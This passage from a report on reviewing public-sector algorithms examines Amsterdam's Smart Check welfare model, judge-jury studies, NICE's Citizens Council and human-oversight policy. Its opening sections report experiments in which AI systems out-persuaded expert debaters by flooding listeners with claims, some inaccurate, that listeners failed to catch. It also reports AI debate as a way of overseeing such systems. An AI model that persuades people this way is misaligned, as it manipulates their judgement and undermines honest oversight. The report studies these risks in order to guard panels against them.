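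The risk to a panel is greater if the system can argue back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI by about 21p.

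The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

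Knowledge of the issue helped only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among relatively uninformed listeners and 5.4 among well-informed ones. The listeners were members of the public, so this does not show how a professional auditor would respond, but it gives little reason to think that knowing a subject is enough protection. Time helped more, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after several months. But a citizens' jury usually votes within days, when most of the effect may still be there.

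In these experiments, each person talked alone with a system instructed to persuade. A welfare system that explains its decisions may have no such instructions, and jurors can discuss its explanations with each other. It would still be sensible to keep any system's answers to jurors' questions short, and to have someone check its factual claims before the vote.

### What if two AI systems argue?

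Organisers could also give the persuasive system an opponent. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Supporters hope that a false claim will be hard to defend if the other system is rewarded for exposing it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. But in the 140 sessions where the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was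 too small to rule out chance.

In later experiments with 507 people, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single adviser did not improve it.

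Since there were two possible answers, 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. Majority votes did better, rising from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, but they had only three to ten minutes, whereas a citizens' jury has several days. AI judges are not an obvious substitute. Debate had mixed effects on their accuracy, and in panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was right.

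Both experiments used factual questions with known answers, so they do not show whether debate would help a panel choose a threshold. A debate can expose a fault only if one side knows about it. Two AI systems could debate whether a loan system was fair without mentioning religion, unless somebody had already run the paired applications.

### Speed and volume

Young's study produced 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. At five minutes each, one person would need about 856 hours to read them. If a jury of 25 divided them up, each member would need about 34 hours, which is most of the time a five-day jury has. For a million decisions, each member would need more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work.

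Specialists cannot read much faster, so they use software to search the records and then read what it finds. Young used pattern matching and other language models to classify the cases. This adds a source of error, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Someone has to work out which method to trust, and a jury could hardly do that from the percentages alone.

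A jury also cannot intervene in decisions that take a second. If a city installs a faulty update on Monday morning and the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will have made 50,000 by the time a jury votes on Friday evening. An expert committee that met once a week would be just as late. Engineers can instead set an automatic limit, so that the system stops if, for example, the number of rejections suddenly doubles. A jury could help choose that limit in advance, since a low one will sometimes delay payments needlessly and a high one will let more wrongful rejections through before anybody looks.

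## What happened when a lay council and experts reviewed the same algorithm?

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups reviewed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm that Amsterdam was developing to select welfare applications for investigation. They included a council of benefit recipients and advocates, the city's privacy officials, a consulting firm and an outside researcher. These reviews are probably the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of lay and expert review, but nobody designed them as an experiment, and the groups saw the algorithm at different stages.

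### What the city was trying to build

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city started designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, people who receive too much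 benefit have to pay it back, so catching an error early can protect the applicant.

Smart Check scored applicants with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from their characteristics, so a reader can see what raised or lowered the score. It considered 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went on to further checks.

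The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that it could learn the mistakes of past caseworkers. If they had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model might overestimate how often that group made errors. The investigations were also unrepresentative. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

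The city also had to decide what would count as fair. It chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
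| Share of people with sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch nationals worse by the first three measures and Dutch nationals worse by the last. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the last measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

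Even the city's measure could hide a difference. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the other nationals and 47% of the Dutch nationals in these data merited investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have called this fair, although the model would have flagged 37% of the other nationals with sound applications and 28% of such Dutch nationals. The difference would be much smaller in a population where nearly all applications were sound.

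### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was a standing advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of interest groups, so it consisted of affected people rather than a random sample of residents.

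Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, describes how the Smart Check team presented the algorithm to the council in late 2021. The team explained the purpose, the data, the variables, a bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' jobs, then answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop, for three main reasons:

- **Age.** The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council argued that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory.
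- **Proportion.** Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought that processing applicants' personal data in this way was disproportionate.
- **Democratic control.** The council objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or political oversight.

The council's objection to age was specific enough for the team to act on, and the team removed age and reduced the number of variables. The council didn't need statistics to find this problem, because it had a list of the variables and could ask whether each was a fair reason to suspect somebody.

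The argument about proportion is harder to assess because the 3% figure is relevant to both sides but does not determine how much intrusion is acceptable. Out of 100 applicants, caseworkers would investigate about seven. If three of the 100 had committed fraud, at least four of the seven investigations would find none. The city could reply that Smart Check was meant to reduce that number, and that caseworkers already read all 100 applications. But the council could answer that comparing every applicant with patterns in other people's files is more intrusive than reading an application, and that 97 of the 100 have done nothing to justify it.

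The city's treatment of its elected councillors gives some support to the third objection. They learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start a pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, also opposed the algorithm. He had previously run Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and had been advising the city informally on its AI systems. After seeing the plan for Smart Check in February 2023, he concluded that it had problems that no technical change could fix. In early November 2023, he recommended that the city stop using it because he thought it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.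 His recommendation was close to the council's, so the dispute was not simply between lay people and experts.

### How testing found a different bias

After the council gave its advice, the city went ahead and tested the model on applications it had received between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human specialists re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, which came in May 2022, showed that people with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and that men were 14% more likely to be than women. These differences arose even though the model wasn't given anyone's nationality or gender.

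The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

The data scientists then tried to correct the bias against migrants by changing how much each past file counted in training. In an invented example, 60 of 100 files from non-Western applicants contain errors, compared with 45 of 100 from Western applicants. The scientists count each faulty non-Western file as 0.875 of a file and each faulty Western file as about 1.17, and adjust the error-free files in the opposite direction. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 52.5%, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

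This corrects the data if past investigators were harder on non-Western applicants. But if the groups did differ in how often they made errors, it hides that difference. The files alone cannot show which is true, because the investigators produced the labels.

After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

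The correction widened other gaps. Lighthouse Reports found a substantially larger difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents with sound applications had already been more likely to be flagged than other people, and that gap grew too. Different base rates bring measures of fairness into conflict, as in the dispute over COMPAS. But a more accurate model can sometimes reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

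De Zwart had warned the city that a model can be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or fair to migrant women overall but unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to distinguish from chance.

### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the register, April to August according to the research site, and June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The research site also says that councillors received the final evaluation in February 2023, before the pilot began. This is almost certainly a mistake for February 2024, because the same page places the evaluation at the end of 2023 and the councillors' final decision on 17 April. HvA's *Slimme Check* (2024), an entry in the Amsterdam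 University of Applied Sciences' research catalogue, dates the page to 19 July 2024.

The accounts also disagree about the results. According to the research site, which gives no figures, Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more applicants than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the applications that needed checking. In their analysis, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test. They also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

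Part of the disagreement may be about what "fewer false positives" means. The research site lists a lower *proportion* of false positives among the pilot's goals. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants and are wrong about 40 of them, while Smart Check flags 100 and is wrong about 55. The proportion of wrong flags falls from 57% to 55%, but 15 more people are wrongly flagged. The disagreement may also depend on when the city counted false positives. In the pilot, an employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, so Smart Check could have produced more wrong flags while fewer people were needlessly investigated. Both explanations are plausible, but neither the research site nor the journalists confirm them.

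The pilot also had no ideal comparison between the algorithm and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's account mentions a human reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports explains that Smart Check fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. Both could be true, since the register describes an employee checking applications after the algorithm had labelled them. That check is useful, but it does not show which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the algorithm. Any comparison therefore had to rely on caseworkers' performance in an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

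The disagreement about bias may be partly about how much evidence is enough. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. The first result could fairly be called "inconclusive", but it would give little reassurance that Smart Check treated men and women equally.

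The journalists' account of the number of people flagged is more convincing because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code. However, data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists depended on it to run their tests and received only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

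Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. A score of 0.56 meant something different for new applicants than for the training files, about half of which had merited investigation. If only 7% of new applications merited investigation, and the two populations were otherwise alike, an applicant who scored exactly 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of meriting it, not 56%. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

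Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

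### Who found what

De Koning doubts that the Participation Council as a whole would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal after the one over child benefits. If he is right that they would have rejected any version, their rejection is weak evidence that this version was bad. Likewise, if Deloitte and the privacy officials would have approved any project documented this thoroughly, their approval is weak evidence that Smart Check was good. Nobody asked either side to review a second algorithm for comparison.

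A council that opposes all algorithms of this kind may still have good reasons, since specialists who know the evidence well also disagree about whether to allow them. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments using algorithms to profile people by risk (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions.

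The council and the data scientists found different faults. The council identified age as a suspect variable and questioned whether the whole project was proportionate. The data scientists found the bias against migrants and men by running the model. The council could not have done the same, because the last applications in that test arrived in late March 2022 and the results came two months after the council gave its advice. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, says the council opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. That was a reasonable warning, though it did not specify which groups engineers should examine.

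Council members might have helped choose which groups to compare. The city never tested whether Smart Check treated parents differently, although an earlier fraud scorecard in Amsterdam had counted parenthood as a risk factor. Van der Vliet had helped found an organisation for women on welfare in the late 1970s. If the city had asked the council, somebody might well have suggested parents, and the data scientists could then have run the test.

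The pilot's failure does not prove that the council was right. The council's most testable claim was that Smart Check would not add significant value. The journalists' account supports this claim, but the research site's account does not. The objection about fundamental rights did not depend on the pilot, since it would have applied even to an accurate and unbiased model.

The council's influence on the final decision is also unclear. Its advice led to changes in the variables, but the council was only advisory, and the city went ahead with the pilot. Groot Wassink stopped the project about 20 months later, after the pilot and de Zwart's recommendation, saying he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. According to the research site, city councillors had concerns similar to the Participation Council's, but this doesn't show that the Participation Council influenced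 them.

A citizens' jury chosen by lot might have reached a different conclusion. Most of its members would never have applied for welfare, so they might have given more weight to saving public money and less to the distress an investigation causes. The Participation Council could explain that distress better, but it could not say how residents in general would weigh it against saving money. The case cannot show whether lay or expert review is generally more reliable, because it involved only one algorithm and one council, and the reviewers had different evidence.

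The process was still unfair after the city stopped Smart Check and went back to relying on caseworkers, whose mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, found this hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's criticisms also applied to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

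The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council withdrew the ordinance behind it, on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, according to an official notice from the municipality (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The proposal came weeks after Groot Wassink announced he was stopping Smart Check, but the timing alone does not show a connection. A successor council has at most 12 seats, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) barred former members of the Participation Council from joining, which would exclude the people who had reviewed Smart Check.

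## How does lay review compare with review by experts and regulators?

One algorithm in Amsterdam is too little evidence to judge whether lay people or professionals make better reviewers, but older institutions provide more. In American criminal courts, a judge and a jury hear the same trial and can each reach a verdict. The British body that decides which treatments are worth their cost set up a panel of citizens in 2002 to advise it on moral questions. Neither case involves AI, so both are better evidence about how lay people weigh harms than about whether they can find faults in software.

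This table rates lay panels, experts and regulators on eight criteria:

| Criterion | Lay panel | Expert review | Regulatory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding technical faults | Poor, except for faults visible in a list of variables or a single file | Good, if the experts can run the system | Good, if the regulator has experts |
| Weighing harms | Good evidence of what the public, or the affected group, would accept | No special authority | Enforces legal limits, which are often vague |
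| Independence | Members usually have little to gain, but organisers control the briefing | Weak if the audited body chooses and pays the auditor | Stronger against companies than against its own government |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the organisers supply | Whatever the client allows | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Speed | Weeks to months | Days to months | Often months |
| Cost | Reasonable for one question, very high for many cases | High at first, low for repeated automated tests | High, but spread over many systems |
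| Consistency | Two panels may disagree | Better on measurements than on moral questions | Better if it publishes its reasons and follows them |
| Power to compel | None of its own | None of its own | Yes, within its legal powers |

Training explains only part of the difference in the first row. The rule of three limits what anyone can conclude from reading only random files, whatever their training, and an expert who receives only the documentation may do little better than a careful juror.

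### Judges and juries in the same trials

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials, and they published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly replicated the study with more than 300 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. These judges recorded their own verdicts before they heard the jury's.

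| Verdicts | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Both figures count half of the hung juries, which reached no verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

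In Eisenberg and colleagues' study, juries seemed to need stronger evidence than judges did before they would convict. Judges rated the evidence from 1 to 7, with 7 most favourable to the prosecution. In cases they rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted in about half. The difference remained when jurors rated the evidence. Among the cases that jurors considered middling, only the judge would have convicted in 37, and only the jury convicted in 10. The study found little sign that jurors had failed to follow complicated evidence, since neither complex evidence nor complex law explained much of the disagreement.

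Choosing how much evidence to require for a conviction resembles choosing a threshold in the welfare office. If convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the probability of guilt is p, then convicting has an expected harm of k(1 − p) and acquitting has an expected harm of p. A juror therefore minimises expected harm by convicting only if p is above k/(1 + k), which is 80% when k is 4 and 90% when k is 9. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but doesn't define it as a number, so a judge and a jury who use different values of k could agree about how strong the evidence is and still reach different verdicts.

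People's stated thresholds may not match the ones they use. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "reasonable doubt" as a probability. The judges' answer was 89% and the jurors' was 79%. These figures suggest that jurors would convict more readily than judges, but in court they convict less readily. The jurors also gave almost the same figure, 77%, for the much weaker civil standard. Twenty-five jurors are too few for a firm conclusion, but a city that asks a lay panel for a value of β should also ask it to decide some actual cases. If the two sets of answers conflict, the panel can discuss why.

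According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), Kalven and Zeisel also attributed some of the disagreement to close evidence, which they thought "liberated" juries to express values from outside the law. This is not necessarily a defect, because the right to a jury trial rests partly on the idea that a jury may decide differently from a judge. But the same freedom lets a jury acquit because its members think the law is too harsh or because they dislike the victim. A panel that reviews AI decisions should therefore give its reasons, so that others can tell which kind of value influenced its decision.

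### Why agreement is not accuracy

Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would often agree by chance, which makes a 75% agreement rate less reassuring. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, excludes the hung juries from the later study, which raises agreement to 77%. Judges would have convicted in about 82% of the remaining cases, and juries convicted in about 70%. If each had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

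Reviews of AI would have the same problem. If a lay panel and an auditor each approved 90% of systems at random, they would agree on about 82% of them, even though neither had learned anything about them.

Agreement does put some limit on accuracy. Suppose a judge and a jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.77 gives two solutions, p = 0.87 and p = 0.13, because a judge and jury who are usually wrong also agree often. Spencer assumes the higher figure, which still means that about one jury verdict in eight was wrong.

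Even the 87% estimate of jury accuracy is probably too high. A judge and jury may both convict an innocent person because they believe the same mistaken witness, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. Spencer shows that his method tends to overestimate the jury's accuracy if judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and both tend to find the same cases difficult. The courts in the study were not a random sample, so the figure does not describe American juries in general.

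Under stronger assumptions, Spencer estimates that juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, with standard errors of 7 and 3 percentage points. Because most defendants were guilty, only about 10% of convictions were wrongful. He also estimates that judges were slightly more accurate overall but convicted a larger share of innocent defendants.

If that is right, whether juries or judges decide better depends on k. Suppose that, over 100 trials, a jury convicts two fewer innocent people than a judge would and acquits five more guilty ones. The judge makes three fewer mistakes, but anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should prefer the jury. For the same reason, an experiment that compared lay panels with auditors would not show which decides better if it reported only the percentage of systems each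 judged correctly.

Neither study included a second judge for each trial. Two judges might also have agreed only about 77% of the time, and if so, the disagreement between judges and juries is little evidence that professionals and lay people decide differently.

### What a citizens' council told NICE about rescue

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments England's National Health Service should pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Its usual limit is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY (Charlton 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*). Money spent above that limit comes at the expense of other patients, whom nobody can identify. Setting the limit is therefore a risk-based moral choice.

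NICE acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the social values of the people the health service served when it established its Citizens Council in 2002, according to *NICE and Fair?*. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016) describes a panel of 30 people who largely reflected the demographics of the UK. NICE set a general question for each meeting, such as how to trade equality against efficiency. The Council considered it in the style of a citizens' jury and reported to NICE's board. The Council's views contributed to the 13 ethical principles that NICE published in 2005.

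The Council and NICE disagreed about the "rule of rescue", the subject of NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006). The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term for the urge to save people in immediate danger, as when a lifeboat searches for one sailor at great expense. The Council voted 21 to 6 for NICE to adopt such a rule, according to The Pharma Letter's *Call to abolish UK's "barbaric" National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported that the Council considered the rule an essential mark of a humane society.

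NICE overruled the Council two years later. It defined the rule as the impulse to help an identifiable person in danger "no matter how much it costs", and replied that spending too much on one patient could deny treatment to others. The Council seems to have held a more modest view than this, which someone could accept while still thinking that cost matters. BioEdge's *British government tightens purse for drugs* quotes the Council's view that people in "desperate and exceptional circumstances" should sometimes receive more help than a "purely utilitarian approach" would justify.

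NICE's objection is still serious. Charlton cites estimates that the health service can produce an extra QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000. Spending £100,000 on one QALY would then deprive other patients of about 7 to 20. Nobody can identify those patients, so a lay panel may underestimate what they lose. Philosophers have generally struggled to explain why being identifiable should give anyone a stronger claim, although there are good arguments for giving priority to people who are very ill. A better question for the Council might have separated severity from identifiability by asking whether NICE should pay more to treat severe illness even if nobody knew who the patients would be.

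NICE later moved some way towards the Council's position. In 2009 it introduced a limit of £50,000 per QALY for some drugs that extend life near its end. According to NICE, its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said when announcing new advice on such drugs that patients and the public placed considerable value on them. In 2013 NICE took over the appraisal of drugs for very rare and severe diseases, for which it now accepts £100,000 per QALY, and up to £300,000 if the benefit is large enough. By the time Charlton wrote, it had recommended all 13 drugs it had appraised this way.

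There is no good evidence that the Council caused these changes. Drug companies had also been pressing for a rule of rescue, and another body had given special treatment to very rare diseases before NICE took over. Charlton argues that NICE's policy on those diseases follows the rule of rescue in practice, even though NICE says it "cannot apply" the rule. She does not think NICE acts because of the rule, but she criticises NICE for not explaining its reasons. Professional bodies are often more consistent than a panel that meets once, because they can write down their principles and apply them to later cases. NICE wrote down its principles but, on Charlton's account, departed from them without fully explaining why.

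### Whose verdict would people accept?

Even an accurate review may fail to settle a dispute if the public rejects the reviewers. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four decisions about whether to remove a controversial post, each attributed to a different decision-maker: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers had assigned both the decisions and the decision-makers at random.

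Participants answered five questions about each decision, including whether they trusted whoever had made it and whether Facebook should keep using that method. The answers were combined into a score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored about 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had predicted that juries would come first. The gap between juries and algorithms was too small to rule out chance. When participants compared all four methods at the end, 41% chose the experts as the most trustworthy and 28% chose the jury. Many worried that jurors would impose their own opinions or that nobody would vet them properly.

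Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it, and could change the score by about 7.4 points. People who strongly disagree with a threshold are therefore unlikely to accept it just because a jury or a committee of professors approved it. The effect of agreement may be smaller for less divisive decisions, since Pan and colleagues chose posts that people disagreed about.

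The experiment is weak evidence against real lay panels, because no jury met. Participants only read a short description of one, and might have been more impressed by a real jury that had spent five days questioning witnesses. They also knew very little about the experts, and one participant asked what the experts specialized in.

The answers suggest that public opinion may not keep reviewers independent. A quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out Facebook's agenda, and only 2% expressed a similar worry about experts or juries. But only 8% of those who considered the experts the most impartial gave independence as a reason. A company could probably gain public approval by appointing people with impressive qualifications, even if it controlled what information they saw.

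### Speed, cost and consistency

A five-day jury of 25 people takes 125 days of members' time, while three auditors working for two weeks take 30. If, for illustration, jurors receive €100 a day and auditors charge €1,000, the jury costs €12,500 and the audit €30,000. Organisers, witnesses and a venue could easily make the jury more expensive than the audit. Either cost is small if it leads to a better threshold for a system that makes a million decisions.

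When the city updates the system every month, auditors can rerun most of their tests with little extra work, but a jury has to meet again. It makes more sense to ask a jury about the trade-off once and call the jury back when the trade-off changes, for instance because a new model finds twice as many errors for the same number of wrongful investigations. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about expert panels, which could make only a small share of a large platform's decisions. They suggest that such panels could write guidelines or hear appeals.

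Repeating a test also makes expert review more consistent, but only for questions that a test can answer. Two auditors who use the same files and definitions should calculate the same false positive rate. They may still disagree about whether that rate is acceptable. Professional training doesn't remove this problem, since framing influences philosophers' intuitions too. Two lay panels may also disagree because of framing, or because one had a more persuasive member. An organiser who convenes only one panel can't tell whether another would have reached a different conclusion.

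### What can regulators and auditors demand in late 2026?

A regulator may be able to demand evidence that a lay panel or private auditor can only request. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who receives public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Before a public body first uses one, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Authorities can demand technical documents and training data, and in some circumstances source code.

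The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for fields such as welfare and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a regulator who wants to examine a welfare algorithm has to rely on other powers, such as those in data protection law.

Some companies have offered access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things an inspector would never think to request. But a pledge doesn't give them a legal right to see files the company would rather withhold, or to stay after criticising the company.

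Payment creates a similar problem. A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and auditors know this. Amsterdam, for example, paid the consulting firm that approved its algorithm, though nothing suggests that the payment influenced the verdict. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and collecting their fees from the companies. But regulators also have a conflict of interest when the system belongs to the government that funds them.

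Legal standards also tend to leave the moral trade-off open. The welfare office could comply with a duty to assess harm by reporting that the low threshold leads to 520 more wrongful investigations and describing how applicants can appeal. An inspector could confirm that the report is accurate without deciding whether detecting 80 more errors justifies those investigations. Legislators could set a maximum for wrongful investigations, but a single limit would hardly suit both a request for a payslip and an unannounced home visit.

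### Can human oversight make things worse?

Many laws rely on an official to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows certain uses of facial recognition if important decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

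Green argues that these policies rest on the assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence contradicts. People who supervise algorithms often rely on them too much. An oversight rule can do harm by letting an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When the system makes a serious mistake, the agency and the software company can blame the official who failed to stop it.

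Suppose every investigation needs approval from one of the welfare office's caseworkers, but they reject only 2% of the flags. Even if all the rejected flags are false positives, the low threshold leads to 780 wrongful investigations instead of 800. The city can claim that a person made every decision, which may satisfy a court or a worried councillor, but almost nothing has changed for the applicants.

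Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, and explicitly distinguishes it from more democratic arrangements such as people's councils. The reasoning behind his criticism applies to any panel that cannot do the task its approval implies, although he did not aim it at lay panels. If a jury reads 50 files and the city then advertises the system as "approved by citizens", the public may think the jury has ruled out biases it could not detect.

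Green would keep both algorithms and human supervision, but he would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification and obtain approval through a democratic review before using the system. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is best able to run the tests. It could also delay a system that is better than the existing process, and caseworkers' own biases would continue in the meantime. To make the comparison fair, the agency should also have to publish evidence about the existing process.

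A lay panel could take part in the second stage. It would need help from experts who had not written the justification, because a well-written document can leave out the most important test.

### Who should do what?

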